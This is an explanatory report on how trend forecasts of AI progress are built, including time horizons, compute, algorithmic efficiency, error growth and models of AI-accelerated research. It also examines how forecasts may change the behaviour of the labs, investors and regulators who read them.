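# Forecasting AI progress when labs and regulators respond to the forecasts

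## What trend forecasts of AI progress are and how their readers can alter the outcome

A trend forecast of AI progress is a prediction about future AI systems based on how fast some quantity has grown and the assumption that this growth will continue. The quantity may be an input to AI development, such as computing power, or a result, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. Forecasters usually also assume, but seldom write down, that publishing the forecast will not change the growth. Laboratories, investors and regulators read these forecasts, and each of them can speed up or slow down AI development. A forecast's *recipients* are the people and organizations that read it and can affect its outcome. A *response* is a change in what recipients do that is caused by the forecast itself, not by the evidence behind it.

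### The quantities that forecasters extend

*Compute* means the processing power and hardware that developers need to train and run AI systems. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in November that new AI compute was doubling every nine months, with quarterly additions having grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because that figure covers the whole industry, a forecaster interested in the largest single training run must still guess how laboratories split their chips between training, experiments and paying customers.

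*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods, which lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. The natural way to measure it is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. The most relevant figure from late 2026 measures this only indirectly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at the AI developer Anthropic from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that share very uncertain. Better methods therefore probably account for much of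 the acceleration, but 1.9 compares two rates of improvement and does not show how fast the compute needed is falling. Prices are an even less precise guide, because they also move with chip costs and profit margins. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for October, noted that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer uses four times the compute and its methods have become twice as efficient, effective compute has risen eightfold, or by three doublings. The measure is attractive because it combines everything that goes into a model in a single number, but laboratories guard both factors. In METR's report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, on the ground that it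 might help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check a current figure for Anthropic's effective compute.

The best-known output measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's version, which uses a success rate of 50%, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It reflects how hard the tasks are for people and doesn't depend on how long the system takes. METR's plot had shown the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains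 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND Corporation review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a doubling time of roughly seven months for the whole period since 2019.

Increasing the time horizon by the same multiple doesn't always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who counts doublings assumes that each requires about the same gain in ability, which is false over that range. The longest tasks have other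 problems. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the results useful.

A *capability index* combines scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into one score. The usual reference is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two estimates cover different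 periods, so they don't necessarily conflict, but a forecaster has to choose one.

A point on the index may not represent a fixed amount of capability. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, so a higher score suggests that a model is better but not by how much. Results on office work are another reason for caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

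### A distribution instead of a line

The simplest trend forecast is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A *stochastic* trend model adds chance, so that the forecast becomes a spread of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The standard version is the random walk with drift:

x(t+1) = x(t) + μ + ε(t+1)

Here x(t) is the quantity in year t, counted in doublings; μ is the *drift*, the average number of doublings a year; and ε is a random shock with an average of zero. Shocks accumulate, so the range of outcomes widens over time. The drift is also uncertain, and this can matter more than the shocks. A horizon that doubles every four months has a drift of three doublings a year and grows 64-fold in two years, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in the same period. A *baseline forecast* extends the fitted trend in this way, with no separate term for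 the response.

In such a model, ε stands for events that do not depend on what the forecaster published, such as a late delivery of chips, a failed training run or a method that works better than anyone expected. It does not cover a laboratory's decision to slow down because of the forecast, since a more alarming forecast might have slowed the laboratory further. Widening the forecast's range does not account for this response, because the response shifts the middle of the distribution by an amount that depends on the published number.

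Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Their summary gives technical and physical examples of causes. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. People who have seen the trend can also change it by acting in response, and an older literature deals with this effect.

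### Morgenstern's argument

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued against published forecasts in *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), when his colleagues hoped that new statistical methods would let them chart the course of the economy. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that a forecast that carries authority and reaches many people causes them to act. Their actions are part of the economy, so they alter the outcome being forecast. Weather forecasts, by contrast, do not change the weather. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce a valid economic forecast.

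People react to forecasts, but their reactions do not necessarily make the forecasts wrong. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved that a published forecast can still come true under certain conditions. Machine learning researchers now use the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

Some AI forecasts clearly meet Morgenstern's condition that a forecast have authority and reach. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly sharing METR's plot, and cites a Google DeepMind engineer who said it first introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. This establishes that recipients see the trend, but it is harder to establish whether they act on it.

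A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if the response to it moves the outcome towards it and *self-defeating* if the response moves the outcome away. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses a medical case of each as a running example. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, nurses arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. The second prediction didn't come true, but it served its purpose by helping the hospital prevent a readmission. Ludwig von Mises gave a self-defeating example from economics in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom will last until December, they will try to sell before December, so the boom ends early.

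A forecast of AI progress might be self-fulfilling. Suppose forecasters publish a trend in which time horizons keep doubling every four months. Investors pay for new data centres because of it, and the extra compute helps keep the doublings going. Chipmakers did something similar with Moore's law. A forecast might also be self-defeating. Suppose forecasters expect AI systems to carry out month-long research projects unaided by a certain date. Regulators respond by restricting the largest training runs, or laboratories postpone them, and the date passes without such a system.

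Whether a forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating depends on whether the response to it moves the outcome toward or away from the forecast, not on whether it predicts fast or slow progress. A forecast of slow progress, for example, can be self-fulfilling if it persuades investors to withhold funding. One forecast can also push different recipients in opposite directions, in which case only the net effect is visible in the data.

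### Forecast, evidence and measure

Forecasters can easily mistake a response to the evidence behind a forecast for a response to the forecast itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that METR's report on Anthropic had led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. Suppose that a laboratory tightened its controls as a result. If it did so because METR had measured a near doubling of speed, it would have done the same had no forecaster extended the trend. The test is whether recipients would behave differently if the evidence stayed the same but the published forecast changed. In practice, evidence and forecasts often arrive together. METR's report contained both the measurement and a conclusion, in which METR professed little confidence, that it had seen no sign of major obstacles to progress over the next 12 months, so nobody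 can tell from a reader's reaction alone which of the two caused it.

The same doubt applies to the clearest recent calls for restraint. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a second essay under the title "We Must Pace the Frontier", and that OpenAI has proposed tracking its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to help with such pacing. These reports show that leading laboratories are willing to talk about slowing down, but their own test results, rather than a forecast, may have made them willing.

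If laboratories slow down whenever measured capability reaches a certain level, the forecaster can include that behaviour in the model, and it won't depend on the published forecast. But if laboratories react to the forecast itself, the published number also affects the outcome.

The other source of confusion is a measure that degrades because developers train towards it. *Goodhart's law* holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Sarma and colleagues illustrate the problem with MMLU, a 2020 test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% that year and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, after which leading models clustered in the high 80s. Some of the rise may have come from exposure to the test itself, since researchers found that GPT-4 could guess missing answer options 57% of the time. To that extent, the score rose without a matching gain in ability.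 A forecast of a benchmark score may therefore come true even if readers draw the wrong conclusion from it about what AI systems can do. A response to the forecast, in contrast, can change how fast ability itself grows.

A gap between scores and usefulness can also arise without Goodhart's law. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate real-world ability because their designers need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out most of the mess of actual work. That bias would exist even if no developer had ever trained towards the test. Forecasts can also trigger Goodhart's law. A laboratory that reads a forecast of next year's index score may train towards the benchmarks in the index to avoid falling behind, which makes the index a less reliable measure of ability.

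### RAND's account of the problem

Sarma and colleagues are among the few reviewers of AI forecasting to directly discuss how forecasts can alter outcomes. They call this reflexivity and give it three paragraphs. They describe forecasts of artificial general intelligence as "inputs into a complex system that responds to expectations". Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may accelerate development, while pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment or breeding complacency. They add that a shared forecast can help firms and governments coordinate, but they warn of errors spreading through a small community of forecasters and laboratories, and of unintended regulatory reactions.

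The passage states the problem fairly but contains no model and no estimate of how large the effect is. Even the direction of the effect is unclear in places. Sarma and colleagues list "regulatory urgency" among the ways optimistic forecasts may accelerate development, although urgent regulation could just as well slow it. Only a model that treats each recipient of a forecast separately, or data on what each of them did, could show whether the forecast speeds up development or slows it.

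### The decisions a forecaster faces

A forecaster whose readers may respond to the forecast first sets a baseline by choosing which measure to extend, how much history to fit, and how wide a range to report. The forecaster then considers which readers would respond and whether they would race or hold back. If the likely response is small compared with the baseline's uncertainty, the forecaster can publish the baseline unchanged.

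If the response to a forecast is too large to ignore, the forecaster can issue a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate distribution for each course of action that recipients might take and leaves the choice among them to the reader. A forecaster who wants a single answer can look for a *self-consistent forecast*, one that equals the distribution of outcomes that results from publishing it, or can start from the baseline and correct it as responses come in. A government that wants to tie a rule to the forecast has to decide whether the forecast or the latest measured value should trigger the rule, knowing that the rule itself gives laboratories a reason to respond. It is best to decide before publication how the forecast will be scored, because a warning that people heeded and a mistaken warning can leave the same record.

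## Fitting the baseline trend and its uncertainty

A forecaster sets the baseline from past values of one measure, such as the time horizon of the best AI system at the end of each year. Exponential growth is easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. With logarithms to base 2, 4 hours becomes 2, 8 hours becomes 3 and 16 hours becomes 4, so each doubling adds 1. To fit the random walk, the forecaster estimates the drift μ as the average of the past yearly changes in the logarithm, and σ, the standard deviation of the shocks, as the standard deviation of those changes.

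When a forecaster estimates drift by averaging yearly changes, the middle values cancel out, leaving the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. A measurement error at either end therefore directly changes the estimate. METR instead fits a straight line to all its data points on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the effect of such errors. However, a fitted line implies that progress returns to the line after a surprise, whereas in a random walk the surprise is permanent, so a system that arrives early raises every later forecast. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied the random walk to the costs of 53 technologies and found it more accurate on average than a fitted line, especially over short periods.

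### How the error grows

Suppose the forecaster has n past yearly changes and looks h years ahead. The forecast is the current value plus h times the estimated drift, μ̂. Subtracting it from the outcome leaves

error = h(μ − μ̂) + ε(t+1) + … + ε(t+h)

The estimate μ̂ is an average over n independent shocks, so its variance is σ²/n. The forecaster repeats the same mistake about drift in each of the h years, which contributes h²σ²/n to the variance of the error. The h new shocks contribute hσ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two contributions add up:

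error variance = σ²(h + h²/n)

Over short horizons, most of the forecast error comes from new shocks. The error from misestimating the drift grows faster with the forecast horizon h, and the two are equal when h equals n, the length of the past data.

This version assumes that the forecaster knows σ. A forecaster who estimates σ from the same few years should use Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With only three yearly changes its variance is infinite, which is why Farmer and Lafond never used fewer than four.

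### The test on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by *hindcasting*, which means fitting the model to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened. The technologies ranged from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. Using only the five most recent yearly changes each time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

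The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about double the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to correlation between years, since years of fast improvement tended to follow one another. When they let 0.63 of each shock carry over into the next year, the predicted errors matched the observed ones. They chose 0.63 because it gave the best match, so the agreement is less impressive, but it is still notable that one number worked for all 20 distances. Estimates from the individual series suggested a smaller carry-over of about 0.25, but that value did not fit the pooled errors. For a forecaster who knows σ, a carry-over of 0.63 nearly doubles the variance of a distant forecast but hardly affects a forecast one year ahead.

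AI forecasters should expect somewhat worse results than these. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The data also contain nothing that improved as fast as recent AI. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost halving about 1.2 times a year, while METR's time horizon doubles three times a year at its four-month pace. Faster technologies were also more erratic. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relation in two ways, and at three doublings a year their equations give a yearly shock of about 1.2 or 2.3 doublings. Both figures are extrapolations, but DNA sequencing already had a yearly shock of about 1.2 doublings at its slower pace, so forecasters should be slow to assume small shocks.

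A forecaster can try to improve accuracy by tying progress to effort instead of the calendar. Wright's law does this for manufacturing by relating a product's cost to the total number of units made so far. In the follow-up study *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from Wright's law and from a steady trend over time usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Much of the error therefore came from events that neither method could foresee.

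### An invented example

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, or 4 on the base-2 scale. The drift is 3 doublings a year, and the yearly shock has a standard deviation of 1 doubling. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, although a drift of 3 matches METR's doubling time of four months.

After one year the median forecast is 4 + 3 = 7, or 128 hours. An 80% *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the outcome with 80% probability. For a normal distribution, it extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the median, here from 53 to 311 hours. A forecaster who has estimated the drift from three years of data needs a wider interval. The error variance becomes 1 + 1/3, the standard deviation 1.15, and the interval 46 to 357 hours.

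The difference affects *coverage*, the share of outcomes that an interval contains. If the forecaster estimates the drift from three years of data and still publishes the narrower interval, its coverage is about 73%. If the forecaster also estimates σ from those three years, coverage drops to about 62%. An interval with 80% coverage in that case would run from 28 to 579 hours if the estimate of σ were also 1. When outcomes fall outside a published interval more often than they should, the only cause may therefore be that the forecaster had too few years of data.

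### From a range of values to a date

People often want to know the *first-passage date*, when the measure first reaches a given milestone. In the example, the milestone is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. This is 3.38 doublings above 16 hours, so at 3 doublings a year the average wait is 3.38/3 = 1.13 years, or 13.5 months.

The spread around that average follows from a short argument, if shocks arrive continuously through the year. Write a for the distance to the milestone and T for the waiting time. At the moment of arrival, drift has contributed μT and shocks have contributed the rest, a − μT. Shocks build up variance at the rate σ² a year for an average of a/μ years, so the variance of a − μT is σ²a/μ. Because a and μ are fixed, that variance also equals μ² times the variance of T. Hence

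variance of T = σ²a/μ³

which is 3.38/27 = 0.125 in the example. The standard deviation is 0.354 years, or 4.2 months. The distribution has a longer tail on the late side, so the median wait, 12.9 months, is shorter than the average.

These figures assume that the drift is known. With three years of data, its standard error is 0.58. The average wait falls to about 11 months if the drift is one standard error higher and rises to about 17 months if it is one standard error lower. The variance of the wait is inversely proportional to the cube of the drift, so slower progress makes the forecast date both later and much less certain.

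The probability also depends on how the question is worded. In the example, the horizon has a 35% chance of being above 167 hours exactly one year from now, but a 41% chance of reaching 167 hours at some point during the year. The second probability is higher because a random walk can cross a level and fall back. Questions about AI milestones should normally use the first crossing, since they concern the best system so far, and that record cannot fall.

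### Which years to fit

METR's estimates show how much the forecast depends on the period used to fit the trend. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and reported doubling times for three periods (METR, 2026). The table applies each doubling time to the invented starting point of 16 hours, leaving out the shocks.

| Data since | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Horizon after one year | Time to reach 167 hours |
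|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 58 hours | 21.8 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 110 hours | 14.6 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 275 hours | 9.9 months |

The one-year forecasts range from 58 to 275 hours, almost as wide as the example's 80% interval of 53 to 311 hours. A forecaster who picks one period and reports only the uncertainty from shocks leaves out about as much uncertainty from the choice of period.

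Farmer and Lafond's results support using a long history. Their forecast errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they could test, as expected if drift stayed constant. If drift has changed, older data bias the estimate. By the error formula with σ = 1, using seven years instead of three reduces the variance of a one-year forecast from 1.33 to 1.14. That gain outweighs the bias from the older data only if the bias is less than about 0.44 doublings a year. METR's estimates for data since 2019 and since 2023 differ by 0.9 doublings a year. If the shocks really had a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 28, so the acceleration is probably real. That calculation is less reliable if the analyst chose the starting year after looking at the plot.

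METR's finding that speed nearly doubled at Anthropic is more direct evidence that drift has changed, but it is uncertain. According to Infobae, METR's overall judgement, which covers only well-defined tasks, ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. It also wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations. The finding concerns one company and its own index, so it justifies giving some weight to a faster drift but not doubling the drift of the whole frontier.

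A recent acceleration may be temporary. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January release, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of compute spending. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute only while it is a small share of the total. A forecaster who accepts this argument should replace a random walk with constant drift with a model that lets the drift decline.

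### When the measuring instrument changes

Some of the change in METR's trend comes from changes in its tasks rather than in AI. METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time for data since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Drift estimated from just that version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released about two years apart, would be about 2.5 doublings a year on the old tasks and 3.2 on the new ones.

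The current level is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a span of 2.1 doublings. The error formula treats today's value as known exactly, so this uncertainty adds to the error it gives. METR computes its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, so they reflect how the estimates might change with a different set of tasks but do not include next year's shocks.

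Long tasks are the hardest to calibrate. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that METR expected to take people at least eight hours, people had completed only five while being timed, and METR used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR's tracking page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, so the January doubling times are not final. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November extend the scale, but they also changed the test suite again. A forecaster would need to re-estimate some older models on the new tasks before joining the new values to the old series.

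METR fits an exponential because it described the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected the S-shaped logistic curve. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the trend, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

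The fitted trend also depends on the choice of tasks and success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. But in October they still failed at more than half the tasks of two to four hours. Naam found that at an 80% success rate, growth in OpenAI's data from June to October was far slower than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. On METR's own tasks, the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. A forecaster interested in dependable research work therefore cannot assume that the drift in METR's 50% trend applies.

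### Splitting growth into compute and algorithms

A random walk does not model human decisions explicitly. Its drift and shocks include the effects of laboratories' spending, hiring and release dates. To see what would happen if a laboratory decided differently, the forecaster has to separate the drift into its causes.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the assumption that the time horizon depends on effective compute. Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its two factors add up, which gives

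horizon growth = elasticity × (compute growth + algorithmic growth)

The *elasticity* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues checked whether the elasticity is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods stay nearly the same while compute varies. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each family and benchmark, and for 95% after they corrected for inefficient use of training data. This supports a constant elasticity, although the test covered only two families and the slope was somewhat flatter among the largest models.

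Forecasters can count chips, but nobody directly observes algorithmic efficiency. Forecasters usually infer it from the gain in capability that remains after they subtract the effect of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to labour or capital and attribute to technology. The remainder also includes the effect of anything the forecaster has mismeasured. If a laboratory used more compute than outsiders think, or trained on better data, forecasters will count the extra gain as algorithmic progress.

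The estimates differ accordingly. Cunningham and colleagues list two for the whole process of building a model, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. As a rough illustration, suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the time horizon doubles every 196 days. The lower estimate then implies an elasticity of 0.47 and the higher one 0.34. Both fit the past trend exactly, so we cannot tell from it which is right. They also give the same forecast as long as compute and algorithms keep improving at the same rates. If training compute stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would grow by 0.8 doublings a year under the lower estimate and 1.1 under the higher one.

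It may also be wrong to treat compute and algorithms as separate sources of progress. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that recent algorithmic progress has been greater at large scales than at small ones. In an extreme case, new methods help only developers with enough compute to use them, so progress stops soon after compute stops growing.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute, and that ideas become harder to find as methods improve. Under those assumptions, algorithmic growth settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental compute. If laboratories also keep the split between training and experiments constant, horizon growth is proportional to the growth of total research compute, so a compute slowdown delays milestones in their model. The main human decisions are how fast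 to expand research compute and, secondarily, how to split it between training and experiments. An appendix adds how many researchers to hire, but the result is the same if staff and compute grow at similar rates. The main model leaves out AI systems that replace researchers, and it would fail if such systems removed the need for more experimental compute.

### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

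A *structural model* describes how inputs produce progress instead of extrapolating past progress directly. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, simulates a leading AI developer where both humans and AI systems write code. Code and experimental compute determine how many experiments the developer can run, and *research taste*, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, determines how much it learns from each. The results improve software efficiency, which combines with training compute to give effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI systems automate more of the coding and their research taste improves, and the cycle repeats.

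The modellers use METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could replace the developer's entire coding staff. This requires judgements about AI, namely how long a horizon that would take and whether each doubling is easier than the last. The model separately represents the developer's decisions about how fast to add staff and compute, how to divide compute among training, experiments and running AI coders, and whether to hand research over to AI as soon as it can. The modellers project the growth of staff and compute outside the model's feedback loop. A laboratory that reads the forecast and delays automation would depart from the simulated path even if every technical estimate were correct.

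Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether the loop is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating if human labour and training compute stop growing. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much capability rises when algorithms improve. If the product exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They set the effect of research effort on algorithms at about 1 and the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product to exceed 1, one extra index point would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

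For comparison, the authors use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear gain, so the reported gain equals about 9% per index point. This is below the threshold, even though the authors think the engineers overestimated their gain.

The margin is thin. The 9% is an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on the value of the next point. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 points, the recent figure would exceed 15%. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume it triples each year, and using the tenfold estimate from their own table instead would lower the threshold to about 7%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported that the share of its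 research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

Their calibrated condition holds hiring and compute fixed, but in a fuller version of the model, AI capability also affects both. More capable systems bring in money that pays for more chips and data, and these make the next systems more capable. The strength of this link depends on how investors and managers behave. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. They also point to politics, noting that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Investors base their expectations partly on forecasts, so publishing a forecast can change the compute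 growth that the modeller treated as fixed.

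## Finding out who responds to forecasts, and in which direction

Forecasters have to look for responses in decisions, because a response will usually be too small to see as a bend in the trend after the publication date. In the invented example, the time horizon grows by 3 doublings a year with a yearly shock of 1 doubling. Suppose a forecast leads the top laboratory to halt for six weeks, and the whole frontier slips by six weeks. The halt removes 3 × 6/52 = 0.35 doublings of growth and lowers the one-year median from 128 hours to about 101, well inside the 80% interval of 53 to 311 hours. Even if the same halt happened every year and forecasters knew the normal drift exactly, they would need about 65 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

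### Recipients, levers and delays

The forecaster first lists the forecast's recipients, then writes down how each one could affect the measured trend, the likely direction of its response, and how long the response would take to show in the trend. The table does this for a forecast of fast progress.

| Recipient | Lever | Likely response | Delay before the trend shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Start of training runs, use of AI in its own research, staff | Hold back for safety, or race to keep its lead | Months |
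| Leading laboratory | Release dates | Withhold models, or hurry them out | Almost none in public data |
| Rival laboratories | The same levers | Race to catch up, or match a slowdown | Months |
| Investors and lenders | Money for chips and staff | Speed up | One year or more |
| Chipmakers, data-centre and power companies | Physical capacity | Speed up | Several years |
| Legislators and regulators | Law, licences, subsidies | Restrain, or subsidise a national race | Months to years, often after an incident |

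These entries are guesses until evidence supports them. Two of the rows also need more care than the table can show.

Release dates have their own row because a laboratory that withholds a finished model slows the public trend without slowing its own progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. A forecaster should therefore say whether the forecast concerns released models or the best models in existence, since a response can move the two in different directions.

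Labs can also respond in both directions at once. A company that expects AI to speed up AI research has reason both to tighten its security and to reach that point before its competitors.

### What counts as evidence of a response

Nobody can directly observe what recipients would have done if they had seen the same evidence with a different forecast, but some facts provide evidence about it. A decision made before the forecast cannot be a response to it, even if the recipient announced it afterward, and announcements often come weeks or months after decisions. The recipient's stated reasons are also informative, although companies have motives to present an ordinary delay as caution or a commercial decision as a public service. If another event, such as a security breach, would have been enough to produce the action, the forecast adds little to the explanation.

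The best opportunities to see who responds to a forecast arise when a published number changes but the evidence doesn't. When METR corrected its curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, its estimates for recent models fell, as did any forecasts that started from those estimates, although the models themselves hadn't changed. A laboratory or investor that changed plans because of the correction would have been responding to the number. Misreadings are useful for the same reason. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been only their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Anyone who had planned around 2027 as the central estimate had responded to a misreading of the forecast. Researchers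 could usefully ask such readers whether the note changed their plans.

A forecaster can also create this kind of evidence before publication by showing recipients different versions of the forecast, with the same supporting data, and asking what they would do. People's stated intentions are a weak guide to their actions, but if the answers don't vary with the forecast, a large response is less likely.

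### The autumn of 2026

Between September and November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for restraint, evaluators and forecasters published alarming numbers, and the company then announced a delay. The full sequence of dates makes it much less likely that the company was slowing down in response to forecasts than these events alone suggest.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR begins its review inside Anthropic |
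| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic discloses a delay to its next model in its share prospectus |
| 29 October | METR ends its review |
| 5 November | METR publishes its report |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | The AI Futures Project publishes a new forecast |
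| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay and gives details of the delay |

In the September essay, Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes the essay as a response to growing concerns about runaway AI. The essay came out eight weeks before METR's report, so neither the report nor the forecasts based on it can have prompted the essay.

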